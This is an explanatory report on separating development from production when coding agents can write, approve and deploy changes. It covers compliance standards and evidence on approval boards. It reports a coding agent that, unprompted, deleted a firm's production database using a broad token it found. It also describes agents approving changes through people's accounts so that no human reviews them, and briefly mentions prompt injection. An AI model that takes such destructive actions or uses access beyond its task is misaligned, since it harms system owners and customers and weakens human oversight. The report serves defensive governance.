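# Separating development from production deployment when coding agents can change live systems

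## What the control is and what it protects against

Separation of duties divides a task so that no single person or account can complete it alone. Accounting departments used it long before software existed. For example, the clerk who enters a payment does not also release it. In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson summarized the idea as "trusting only two different people when they act together".

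Production means the live systems and data that customers or the business depend on. A production change is any alteration to code, configuration, infrastructure or data structure in those systems, so editing one number in a settings file counts as much as adding a feature. Many organisations do not let the person who writes a change release it alone. That rule dates from when people wrote every change. Coding agents (AI systems that write code and run commands through tools, taking some steps that no person individually directs) now write many changes and can also release them.

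### One change from start to finish

Pellam is an invented payments firm with 20 engineers, one main repository (the shared store of its code and its history) and one production environment. Its engineers merged 100 changes a week before they had coding agents, and now they merge 250. Every number about Pellam is an assumption.

Suppose one of the engineers, Ines, finds that refunds in Japanese yen are off by a factor of 100 because the code assumes every currency has two decimal places. She writes a fix in her own copy of the code, so production hasn't changed yet.

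She then opens a pull request, which submits her change for review before it joins the main copy of the code. In peer review, a colleague who did not write the change examines it, and here that colleague is Martin. He points out that the Korean won has no decimal places either, Ines adds it, and he approves.

The next step is the merge, which adds the approved pull request to the main copy. Ines can do this herself, but only because Martin has approved the request. Pellam uses branch protection, a set of repository rules that block a merge until stated conditions, such as an approval, are met. Without those rules, Ines could merge the pull request even if Martin had not read it.

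Finally, Pellam's pipeline puts the fix into production. The pipeline is the automated system that builds, tests and deploys merged code. It uses a machine account with permission to change production, called a deployment identity, so neither Ines nor Martin needs a production password.

The steps are write, approve, merge and deploy. At Pellam, Ines wrote and merged the code, Martin approved it, and a machine deployed it. Martin's approval was the only step done by a second person, so the control depends entirely on it and works only if nobody can merge or deploy without it. Under the traditional rule described in *Separation of Duties* (2023), a post on a personal blog, developers never deploy and operations staff never write code. The post recommends replacing that rule with roughly what Pellam does.

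### Why a second person helps

The classic worry is a dishonest insider such as Davis Lu, a developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio. After a reorganisation in 2018 cut his responsibilities and his access, he began sabotaging the company's systems, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. He planted code that crashed servers, along with a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The kill switch went off in September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users. In August 2025, a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

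Lu had named the function IsDLEnabledinAD, for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's directory of user accounts. A colleague who had to review that line before it went live would have had reason to ask why the code checked one employee's account. But the department did not describe what review the company required, so the case does not prove that review was missing or that it failed. Lu also deleted encrypted data on the day he had to hand in his laptop, which a rule about approving code would not prevent.

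Requiring a second person provides much of the protection against an insider like Lu even before that person reads anything. The insider has to recruit an accomplice or slip something past a colleague, and either attempt creates a witness. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, is based on the premise that two authorised people are much less likely to conspire than one is to misbehave alone. NIST's *Separation of Duties*, from the US standards institute, likewise refers to reducing "malevolent activity without collusion".

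A second person can't deter honest mistakes, such as Ines forgetting the won, and helps only by noticing them. The Missouri Office of Administration expects that a second operator "will often catch mistakes", which is plausible, but the benefit depends on how often. If 4 in every 100 of Pellam's changes carry a fault that would hurt customers, and reviewers catch half of them, two faults reach production in a week of 100 changes and five in a week of 250. If the heavier load tires reviewers so that they catch only a quarter, seven or eight of the faults in those 250 changes reach production.

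The control also protects against a stolen or misused account. Someone who obtains Ines's password or access token (a string of characters that lets a program log in on her behalf) could submit a change in her name. The protection comes mostly from Martin having a separate account. An early draft of SLSA, an open specification for protecting software against tampering between its source code and its users, aims to require an attacker to compromise the accounts of two organisation members to publish code. Even if Martin sees nothing odd in the code, he may ask Ines about it and learn that she never wrote it.

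That protection fails if one actor controls both accounts. In an example from SLSA, an attacker opens a pull request from a secondary account and approves it from a primary one. According to the specification, the second account is often a bot's. An engineer who can steer a bot with approval rights can therefore approve their own changes. SLSA's usual remedy is to bar bots from contributing or reviewing, or to require more human reviews where bots are allowed to do so.

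In notes on a drafting session, SLSA (2025) called two-party review its strongest control against many kinds of source code tampering. The requirement is controversial among the project's own contributors, according to the same notes, because a project with a single maintainer has no second person to review changes. Small offices have the same problem, and they usually use a compensating control, which is a different safeguard used when the normal one isn't practical. Missouri's examples are closer vetting of staff and more auditing. Pellam has 20 engineers, so a shortage of people wouldn't justify skipping two-party review there.

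### What gets past two people

A colleague's approval does not eliminate the risk of a rogue actor, although the 2023 blog post claims that it "eliminates rogue actor". SLSA lists three ways to defeat code review, none of which the specification currently addresses: two trusted people collude, an author disguises a harmful change as a harmless one, or a reviewer approves without looking. For collusion, it suggests that a firm can require more reviewers or more senior ones, but warns of diminishing returns. That warning seems right, because a third approver makes a conspiracy harder to arrange but also makes it easier for each approver to assume that the other two read the change.

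Two people can miss the same mistake without either of them meaning harm. Ines and Martin now believe that the yen and the won are the only currencies without decimal places, but the Chilean peso has none either. Martin can read the fix carefully and still approve it because he and Ines share the mistaken belief, and a third engineer from the same team may well share it too. A test that checks every refund against the official list of currencies would do better here than another reviewer, which is one reason the pipeline tests the code as well as deploying it.

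### People, environments and accounts

"We have separation of duties" can describe three quite different arrangements, and a firm can have any of them without the others.

Separating people means that whoever writes a change does not also approve it, or does not also deploy it. Missouri's guideline goes further and calls for different individuals to handle development, testing and administration. Separating environments means keeping production apart from the places where engineers try things out, such as staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system. Separating accounts means giving each login or token only the permissions its job needs, so the credentials for trying things out cannot access production.

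A team can easily build one part of the control and assume it has the rest. If Pellam had a perfect staging environment but no approval rule, Ines could rehearse her change there and then release it on her own. If it had a strict approval rule but all 20 engineers shared an administrator password, any of them could bypass the rule.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch and, unprompted, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the database. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, said the agent had found a token on the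 user's machine that gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or one environment within it, though Abdelwahab conceded that its screens did not make the choice obvious.

Staging and production were separate, but the same credential worked in both. Railway later recovered the data, including the three months of bookings that Crane had initially said were gone. Peer review could not have helped because the agent sent its command directly to Railway without opening a pull request.

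### What a coding agent adds

An agent can perform any of the four steps. It can write the yen fix from a one-sentence instruction, and the person who gave the instruction is then the requester. It can approve the change as an AI reviewer, a system that reads a pull request and comments on it or approves it. It can merge the change with one command. It can also deploy. The head of the hosting platform Vercel said in June 2026 that coding agents trigger more than half of its roughly six million deployments a day, up from under 3% six months earlier. paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, points out that this total includes previews, which are temporary copies for looking at a change, so the figure measures who starts deployments, not production traffic.

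Often the agent does all this with a person's own permissions. An agent on Ines's laptop can use whatever logins Ines has left there, and a pull request that it opens through her account looks in the repository like hers. Now suppose Martin asks his own agent to review it, and that agent approves through Martin's account. The log shows two accounts and two names, branch protection is satisfied, and no human being has read a line. (Amazon staff described AI tools running with an operator's permissions and no second approval before two outages, as Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, relays from the Financial Times; Amazon acknowledged one outage and blamed a misconfigured role, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.)

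Using an agent can also remove a less obvious check. When Ines wrote the fix by hand, she had thought about every line before Martin opened it. If an agent writes it and Ines passes it along unread, Martin is the first person to read it. This is probably common. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a vendor of code-checking tools, only 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the code's history). For changes written by a robot, SLSA prescribes review by two people, not counting the robot.

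Pellam's engineers also have more to review. At 100 changes a week, each engineer had to approve about one per working day. At 250, each has to approve about two and a half, and those changes may also be larger. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that told its engineers to double their output with AI, found a median of 66 changed lines in AI-written pull requests, compared with 41 in the others. If all of Pellam's changes went from the smaller size to the larger, each engineer's daily reading would grow roughly fourfold, from about 41 lines to about 165, which is more than people can absorb by concentrating harder.

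At the company in that study, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open source, 79% of the merged pull requests that people produced together with AI drew no outside review or comment, though volunteer projects are a poor guide to a payments firm. paddo cites Faros AI telemetry covering 22,000 developers, in which changes merged with no review rose 31.3%, but without a starting level, that figure doesn't show how common such merges are.

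*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a reason not to blame AI tools for all missing code review. It counted a pull request as reviewed if a human other than the author had formally reviewed it. The review rate for pull requests without AI stayed at about 80% throughout. The rate for those with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that much of it reflects who uses AI heavily. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, so this group was already skipping many reviews before agentic tools were in use.

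The missing review did not lead to a surge of visibly botched work at the company with the doubling mandate. Changes that undid earlier changes grew 1.4-fold per developer, while pull requests overall grew 1.8-fold. This is mildly reassuring about honest mistakes, or at least about those that somebody noticed and reversed. It is not reassuring about the other two risks, because a planted kill switch or a change sent from a stolen account can sit in production for months without anyone thinking to undo it.

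## What the standards require and what they leave open

The main standards require organisations to approve changes and to limit who can alter production. None requires a separate team to release software, and they mostly let each organisation decide which duties to divide. Several assume that the approver is a person, but that assumption usually appears in an explanatory note or in a clause that applies only under certain conditions.

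If Pellam handles card payments, sells to businesses and US government agencies, and is listed in the United States, five sets of rules are relevant to its releases. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is the catalogue of controls for US federal systems. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) covers firms that store, process or transmit card data. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls against published criteria. ISO/IEC 27002 is an international guide to security controls, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a US law on financial reporting by listed companies.

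| Rule | What it demands | Separate release team? | Human approver presupposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-5 | List the duties that need separating and set access rights to match | No | It separates "individuals" but names no approver |
| NIST CM-3 | Review, approve or reject, and record controlled changes | No, but some body must oversee the process | Not expressly |
| NIST CM-5 | Restrict who can change the system | No | Its discussion refers to "individuals" |
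| NIST CM-5(4) | Two authorisations for changes to chosen components | No | Yes, according to its discussion |
| NIST CM-5(5) | Limit production privileges and review them regularly | No | It concerns access, not approval |
| PCI DSS 6.5.1 | Documented approval, testing and a way to recover from failure | No | Only in the guidance |
| PCI DSS 6.5.3 | Separate production from other environments through access controls | No | It concerns access, not approval |
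| PCI DSS 6.5.4 | Separate roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live | No | Only in the guidance |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | Review by someone other than the author, plus management approval | No, but often a third person | Yes, where the firm performs manual reviews |
| SOC 2 CC8.1 | Authorise, test, approve and implement changes | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 27002 5.3 | Separate conflicting duties | No | Implicitly, since the duties belong to people |
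| ISO/IEC 27002 8.31 | Separate and secure development, test and production environments | No | Not expressly |
| ISO/IEC 27002 8.32 | Follow change management procedures | No | Not expressly |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Assess internal control over financial reporting | No | It contains no rule on approving software changes |

### NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organisation

Each control in SP 800-53 has a statement, which sets the requirement, and a discussion, which explains it. Many statements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Under AC-5, an organisation must document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and define access rights to support that separation. The duties are one of these blanks, so AC-5 requires an organisation to separate developers' duties from others only if the organisation has listed them.

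Pellam could write there that the author of a change may not approve it. It could instead list only finance duties and leave software out, which would be a poor choice but would not contradict the control statement. The only specific example in NIST's discussion is that security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. NIST adds that violations can span several systems. Ines might be unable to approve her own pull request in the repository but still have administrator rights in the cloud account, and neither system's settings alone would reveal the problem.

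CM-3, on configuration change control, is closer to daily release work. It requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change to control, review each proposed change of those kinds, approve or reject it with security and privacy in mind, and keep records. The organisation also chooses a body to oversee the process, often a change advisory board (a group outside the development team that approves changes before release). CM-3 does not require the author and the approver to be different people, so Pellam would have to use AC-5 to require that.

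The text of CM-5 in STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change* requires organisations to "define, document, approve, and enforce" restrictions on who can change a system. Its discussion lists workflow automation as a permitted kind of restriction, so Pellam can comply partly by using a pipeline that blocks unapproved code. The discussion also limits access for initiating changes to "qualified and authorized individuals". A coding agent that starts a change unprompted does not fit that description, but when Ines gives the agent a task, Pellam can reasonably argue that she initiated the change.

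CM-5(4), one of the optional additions to CM-5 that NIST calls enhancements, requires dual authorization for changes to whatever components the organisation selects. These changes cannot occur unless "two qualified individuals approve and implement" them, according to *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, a copy of NIST's text. Both people must be able to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and both are accountable for the change. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to other people to make collusion harder.

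This is the clearest requirement for two humans in the NIST controls. An AI reviewer is not an individual in the ordinary sense, and an organisation cannot hold it accountable as it would an employee. The wording is less clear about whether an author can be one of the two. Ines and Martin could be the two individuals at Pellam, since the wording doesn't exclude people who worked on the code. But if an agent wrote the change and Ines never read it, it would be hard to say she had judged it.

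CM-5(5) requires organisations to limit privileges in production and review them regularly. One reason, which myctrl.tools' *CM-5(5) Privilege Limitation For Production And Operation* relays from NIST, is that developers may not know which business processes depend on a component. An engineer at Pellam who shortens a database timeout to speed up refunds could break a finance report she has never heard of. This reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that has seen only part of the code.

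Whether an organisation must meet these rules depends partly on its baseline, a starting set of controls matched to the harm that a failure would cause. NIST includes AC-5 in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, while CM-5 is in all three. Open Security Architecture places neither CM-5(4) nor CM-5(5) in a baseline. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, includes CM-5(5) but not CM-5(4) in its moderate list, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, a commercial comparison of standards. Pellam could therefore sell to many government customers without adopting the dual authorization in CM-5(4). FedRAMP requires the privilege review at least quarterly, according to myctrl.tools' *CM-5(5) Access Restrictions for Change*.

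The least-privilege control, AC-6, applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent running under Ines's login. Under one enhancement, an organisation prevents software it selects from running with more privileges than the person using it has. NIST warns that the software may otherwise indirectly give that person more privileges than the organisation assigned. Pellam would have this problem if any engineer could instruct an agent that held the deployment identity's credentials.

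The IRS's *2.125.1 Change Management Policy* (2026) shows how a US agency makes such general rules specific. It requires "separate individuals or roles" to initiate, assess, authorise, implement and validate a change. No individual may control a change from start to finish, and whoever authorises it must be independent of whoever implements it. In an emergency, staff may use compensating controls instead, but they must document and justify the departure and review it afterwards.

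A firm that copied the IRS phrase "or roles" could make one agent the assessor and another the authoriser, then claim that no individual had end-to-end control because no individual had taken part. The IRS presumably did not intend this, since it also requires authorisation from "designated authorities". Pellam could prevent this claim by writing "a person other than the requester" where it means a person.

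### PCI DSS is more specific about software

PCI DSS 6.5.3 requires firms to separate production from development and testing environments and to enforce the separation with access controls. A credential that works on both sides, as at PocketOS, would leave the separation largely unenforced.

Requirement 6.5.4 calls for separating "roles and functions" between those environments "such that only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". The PCI Security Standards Council says this is because fewer people then need access to production, and two people would have to collude to hide something. The traditional split between developers and operations staff would satisfy the requirement, but the requirement does not mention an operations team. Pellam's arrangement seems to satisfy it too, since engineers work outside production, only the deployment identity can change production, and the pipeline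 deploys only code that a second engineer approved.

Approval comes under 6.5.1, which applies to changes to any production component, including configuration. The firm must record the reason for the change, its security impact and its approval by "authorized parties". It must also test the change and have a procedure for returning to a secure state if the change fails.

Pellam's routine may fall short of 6.2.3.1, the rule on manual code reviews. Under this rule, a knowledgeable person other than the author must review the code, and management must review and approve it before release. Someone who is not a manager can fill the management role only if the firm has formally made them accountable for release control and they are "neither the original code author nor the code reviewer". If Ines and Martin are both ordinary engineers, Pellam needs a third person. If Martin were a manager, he could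 arguably do both jobs, because the ban on combining them appears only in the note about people who stand in for management.

Adding that person could create a bottleneck. At 250 changes a week, one release approver would handle 50 per working day, which would take more than eight hours at ten minutes each. However, the Council describes the purpose as management approval "that the code was reviewed". On that reading, the approver confirms that a proper review took place without repeating it. The requirement also does not require management to approve changes one at a time, so Pellam could seek approval for a release containing several.

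The Council's guidance also describes code review as "a tiring process", recommends reviewing small amounts of code at a time, and advises firms to monitor reviewers' workload. These are recommendations, so Pellam would not breach 6.2.3.1 merely by sending Martin more code than he can read, even though his review would offer less protection.

### Does "individuals" exclude an AI reviewer?

The word "individuals" in 6.2.3.1 means the reviewers must be human, but the requirement applies only "if manual code reviews are performed". The broader requirement, 6.2.3, covers all bespoke and custom software, and its notes allow manual reviews, automated reviews or a combination. An AI reviewer is an automated process in the ordinary sense, so 6.2.3.1 would not apply to a firm that used only AI reviewers.

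Oddly, if Pellam keeps Martin as a reviewer, it must also have management approval under 6.2.3.1, but if it replaces him with an AI reviewer, 6.2.3.1 no longer requires a human reviewer or management approval. Pellam would still have to meet 6.2.3. The automated review would have to check the code against secure coding guidelines and look for existing and emerging vulnerabilities, not just comment on style, and Pellam would have to correct what the review found before release.

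The firm would still need approval by "authorized parties" under 6.5.1. That term does not strictly mean people, but the guidance beside it recommends approval by "individuals with the appropriate authority and knowledge". The most sensible reading is that software may review the code for security, while a person should approve the change for production. The permission for automated review comes from text attached to a requirement, but the expectation of a human approver comes only from guidance, so a firm that wants to rely on it should write it into its own policy.

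### What small teams may do

A note to PCI DSS 6.5.4 makes an allowance for "environments with limited personnel", where people have to perform several roles. A firm in this position can meet the same goal with additional procedures that provide accountability. In the PCI Security Standards Council's example, someone who is both developer and administrator uses a powerful account in the development environment and a separate account with ordinary user-level access in production.

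The allowance lets one person hold two roles, but changes must still be reviewed. Under 6.2.3.1, that person cannot be the sole manual reviewer of their own code. A firm with one developer could pay an outside reviewer, because the Council accepts "knowledgeable third-party personnel", or it could use automated review. The minimum is that no single individual should control a process from end to end "without an independent checkpoint", as the guidance to 7.2.1, a separate requirement on access, puts it.

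The Council does not define "limited personnel", so the note sets no cutoff for the number of engineers. Pellam, with 20 engineers, would struggle to use it. It would not make sense to count agents as staff, because a two-person firm with ten agents still has only two people who can answer for a release, even though it can write far more code.

Agents also make the two-account arrangement less reliable. It assumes that the developer picks the right account for each job, but an agent on the same laptop may be able to use both. In that case, the second account's limited access protects production, rather than the developer's habit of switching. If that account could deploy, having two accounts would do little to separate development from production.

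ISO/IEC 27002 similarly acknowledges, in its guidance on control 5.3, that small organisations find segregation difficult, and suggests monitoring, audit trails and management supervision where they cannot achieve it.

### SOC 2, ISO and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

SOC 2 criterion CC8.1 requires the company under examination to authorise, design, develop, test, approve and implement changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. It assigns all of these steps to the company and does not require different people to carry them out. The Art of Service's comparison *FedRAMP Moderate* lists segregation of duties under CC6.3, a neighbouring criterion on access, and not under CC8.1.

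The company describes the controls it uses to meet the criterion, and the accountant examines whether they are suitable and whether staff follow them. Pellam could describe one human approval for every merge or a different rule for low-risk changes. CC8.1 does not specify a number of approvals, but if Pellam promises two and often obtains one, it is breaking its own rule. A company could also use AI approval, but it would have to convince the accountant that the arrangement controls the risk.

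ISO/IEC 27002 addresses the subject in three controls. Under 5.3, organisations should separate conflicting duties and areas of responsibility. The examples in the guidance include initiating, approving and executing a change, and developing software and administering production systems. Under 8.31, organisations should separate development, test and production environments. The guidance adds that a single person should not be able to change both development and production without prior review and approval. Under 8.32, changes should follow change management procedures, which include authorisation and testing.

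The guidance on 8.31 is the closest ISO comes to Pellam's rule. It allows one person to work in both environments, provided that review and approval come first. Ines could therefore write a change and start its deployment after Martin had approved it. The guidance refers to a "single person", so a literal reader might exempt an agent that can change both environments. That would be a mistake, because such an agent creates the same risk and can act much faster.

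Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting, and at larger listed companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on it. The Act contains no rule about developers or software releases, but it affects them indirectly. If Pellam's refund code calculates amounts that end up in its accounts, those accounts are reliable only if nobody can change the code without authorization.

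Auditors therefore look at general IT controls, which cover access to programs, changes to programs and computer operations. Keeping developers from releasing their own unreviewed code is a common control over program changes. It comes from audit practice that grew up around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though many companies describe it as a requirement of the Act itself. If Pellam can show that nobody changes financial systems without independent approval, it has no statutory reason to create a release team.

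### Official guidance on AI and approval

The PCI Security Standards Council has addressed the question more directly in a set of AI principles. It writes that AI systems "cannot accept or take on responsibility" and so are unsuitable for operations that require someone to accept responsibility formally, such as management-level approvals. An AI system therefore should not fill the management role in 6.2.3.1, whatever its technical skill.

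The Council permits AI systems to inform an approval decision and to act after a person has made it. AI systems may also create, test and deploy software, but a firm should not fully automate the chain from creation to deployment. At Pellam, one agent could write the yen fix, an AI reviewer could comment on it, and another agent could deploy it, as long as a person such as Martin was involved and responsible. These principles are guidance, and the Council uses "must" only when it says that AI systems must comply with its standards that already apply.

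It is unclear how specific the human approval has to be. In an example about software patches, the Council accepts anything from blanket approval to separate approval for each system, depending on a risk analysis. A firm might extend this to one standing approval for everything its agents produce. That would be hard to reconcile with keeping a human in the loop, because the person would have approved the changes before they existed. A standing approval for a narrow class of change, such as a tested patch to one known component, is easier to defend.

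The Council makes one exception to prior approval, allowing an AI system to isolate a machine or slow network traffic during an attack without waiting for a person. It warns that attackers might misuse this power to make a service unavailable, so the exception covers defensive steps but not deploying a quick code fix.

Firms should also be able to trace an agent's actions to the agent and hold a human responsible for them. The Council says ultimate responsibility "must come down to a single individual", but CM-5(4) makes both individuals accountable. The Council does not settle whether the single individual should be the requester or the approver. It recommends that AI systems have their own credentials and that logs capture prompts and reasoning where possible. An agent that works through Ines's account does not meet the recommendation on credentials.

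Guidance from government security agencies is less specific. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. That guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), warns that attackers can redirect agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as an email (prompt injection).

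The agencies recommend human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Their examples include system resets and deleting critical records. The deletion of PocketOS's database would qualify. Whether an ordinary code deployment qualifies depends on the system. A payments firm, for example, would probably treat a change to refund calculations differently from a new colour on a help page. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended minimum permissions for agents and human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions".

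NIST is preparing overlays that adapt SP 800-53 controls to particular technologies, but it has not yet published those for agents. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a volume on agents will be the last of five, and NIST intends to finalise the series in 2027. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* treats a single agent and several agents working together as separate cases, a distinction that could matter when one agent writes a change and another approves it.

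On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project to follow an executive order that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in agencies' vocabulary. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent cases as proposed. Agencies that already use coding agents therefore have to apply AC-5, CM-3 and CM-5 in their existing form and decide for themselves where "individuals" should exclude agents.

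## The dispute between approval boards and DevOps teams

The standards leave each organisation to decide who approves a change. Many large organisations chose a change advisory board, while DevOps teams wanted approval to come from a colleague of the person who wrote the change. In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it share responsibility for releases, often as one team. The DevOps side has largely won the argument for everyday changes, although many financial firms still have boards. There is fairly good evidence that boards slow releases, but the evidence on whether they prevent failures is much weaker than either side tends to admit.

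### The case for a board

In the older arrangement, developers finish a release and hand it over with a description of what it does. An approval board decides whether and when to deploy it, and then operations staff install it. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, from the deployment tool vendor Octopus Deploy, gives the usual reasons for setting up a board: complying with a law such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, separating duties, or improving reliability after a series of failed deployments.

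The best argument for a board is that its members know things nobody can learn from the code. Suppose Ines wants to release her yen fix on the evening Pellam's finance team closes the monthly accounts, and another team plans to move the ledger database that same night. Martin could read every line of the fix without learning either fact. A board with people from finance and operations could postpone the release to the next day.

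A board is also more independent than Martin, who works with Ines, shares her deadlines and will need her to review his code next week. An operations manager on the board has no stake in the refund deadline and may be the one called if the release goes wrong.

The handover also hinders dishonest insiders. A developer like Davis Lu would need a board to approve his code and somebody else to install it. But the board and the installer might not read the incriminating line, so this protection depends more on restricting his access than on code review.

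### Delay, batches and distance

DevOps teams object first to the delay that approval boards cause. If Pellam had a board that met every Thursday and Ines finished her fix on a Friday, customers in Japan would keep receiving wrong refunds for another six days.

Waiting also makes releases larger, because changes pile up and go live together. On the earlier assumptions, five faulty changes reach production in a week when Pellam merges 250. With a weekly release, all five go live on the same evening, along with 245 sound changes. Engineers then have to work out which changes caused the trouble, and if they undo the whole release, they lose the sound ones as well. If Pellam releases changes one at a time, the newest is the likely cause of any new trouble, and Ines can undo just that change. This objection holds even if the board's judgement is excellent, because the harm comes from making changes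 wait.

The third complaint is that board members are too far from the code. DORA, the DevOps Research and Assessment group, now part of Google Cloud, concedes in its guidance that boards are good at announcing changes, but warns that their members may not understand the implications. Board members also have very little time for each change. A two-hour meeting would allow 72 seconds each for 100 changes, or 29 seconds each for 250. No reviewer would notice the Korean won in 29 seconds. A board at Pellam would have to concentrate on the riskiest changes and approve the rest with little scrutiny, or never see them.

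### What the surveys found

In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) report the research that DevOps advocates cite most. Over four years from late 2013, they collected more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations, ranging from tiny start-ups to companies with more than 10,000 employees. They looked for statistical links between how people said their teams worked and how well those teams delivered software.

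Four measures matter in this dispute. Deployment frequency is how often a team releases, and lead time is how long a change takes to get from the shared code into production. Time to restore is how long the team takes to repair a failure that affects users. Change fail rate is the share of production changes that degrade the service and need fixing.

Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board did worse on the first three measures, and external approval was not correlated with change fail rate. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that such approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all". They recommended peer review combined with a pipeline that detects and rejects bad changes.

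That conclusion concerns boards that must approve every production change. According to *Chapter 7*, a reader's study notes on the book, the researchers compared four arrangements: outside approval of all production changes, outside approval of high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. A firm that sends its board only a few dangerous changes therefore can't learn much from the conclusion.

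DORA's 2019 State of DevOps report, *Accelerate*, came closer to that case. DORA asked almost 1,000 respondents about formal approval of "significant changes" by a board or senior manager. Respondents whose organisations had such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with lower change fail rates. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow the process and make batches of changes larger, and so are associated with more failures.

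The report also found that people who clearly understood their organisation's approval process, and were confident of getting a change through it in reasonable time, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group. An organisation that keeps its board can still gain by telling people exactly what the board needs to see.

(One sentence in the 2019 report is confusing. It describes earlier research as finding that heavy approval was negatively correlated with change failure rates, which would literally mean fewer failures. The next paragraph cites the same earlier research for finding no such benefit, so the first sentence is probably a slip.)

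### Why the correlations do not settle it

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against boards than it may seem. DORA placed only 12% of respondents in the low-performing group, so even at 2.6 times the rate, fewer than a third of respondents with formal approval could have been in it. DORA also defined the groups partly by lead time and deployment frequency. Waiting for a board lengthens lead time almost by definition, which explains some of the link between boards and "low performance".

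The failure measure has a different problem, which is that the 2019 report gives change fail rates in wide bands. The elite, high and medium groups all have a median in the lowest band, 0 to 15%. If a board cut a payments company's change fail rate from 4% to 2%, the company would benefit greatly but stay in the same band, so the survey could easily miss the improvement.

Octopus Deploy acknowledges that some firms create approval boards because their deployments keep failing. Boards would therefore be more common in troubled firms even if every board helped. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals, and argues that this makes things worse. That may be true, but a survey that questions people only once can't show whether boards cause the problems or the problems lead firms to create boards.

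Old technology could produce the same pattern. A bank with a 30-year-old core system may have a board because changes to that system are dangerous, and may release slowly for the same reason. DORA checked the effects of industry, company size and respondents' experience, but it does not list the age of the systems among its controls.

The sample also leans towards the DevOps side. DORA recruited through its own and its sponsors' contacts, social media and people who passed the survey on, and it acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to teams familiar with DevOps. Such teams may well be more annoyed by approval boards than most.

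The researchers have a reasonable defence for not running a proper experiment. Companies won't sacrifice profits to join a control group, as DORA points out, so such experiments are rarely possible. The team also described in TechBeacon how it checked that its questions measured what it intended. Those checks make the answers more trustworthy, but they don't show that a correlation is causal. An endorsement printed in the 2018 book nevertheless credits the book with proving "a causal link".

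Martin Fowler, a software engineer who wrote one of the book's forewords, was more careful. He noted that the surveys capture subjective perceptions, wondered how well the sample represented the industry, and said he would have more confidence once other teams confirmed the reasoning by different methods. He also worried that the findings agreed so well with what he already advocated. *A review of Accelerate*, by a practising software engineer, is harsher about the book's claim to have scientifically validated a set of practices, but finds its broad recommendations "mostly fine". That seems about right for approvals, since small releases and close review make sense for reasons that don't depend on the surveys.

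### A million changes at financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used a different method, as Fowler wanted. It examined the records of over a million production changes that financial firms made in 2019. Its main sample was 23 firms, made up of eight in wholesale finance, eight in retail and seven in insurance. It also sent questionnaires to the firms and their board members, and held workshops.

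| Kind of change | Approximate number | Share that led to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | 33,000 | 1.5% |

Firms class a change as major when they consider it high in risk or impact, and major changes usually need approval from management and the change advisory board. The FCA found that these changes were more than twice as likely to cause an incident as changes in general. It also found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected nothing all year. It questioned whether boards provide much assurance, and suggested that many act more like "flight control", coordinating changes without judging whether each one is sound.

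Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites the FCA's findings, alongside the conclusion of Forsgren and colleagues, as further proof that boards are ineffective. But the FCA did not compare firms with boards to firms without them, so its figures can't show what effect boards have.

The approval rate is a poor measure of a board. If 5 in every 100 major changes would cause an incident, a board with perfect foresight would reject those five and approve the other 95, so its approval rate would also be above 90%. A board can also be useful without rejecting anything. Developers may prepare more carefully because they expect questions, or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. The board may postpone a change or require a better rollback plan before approving it.

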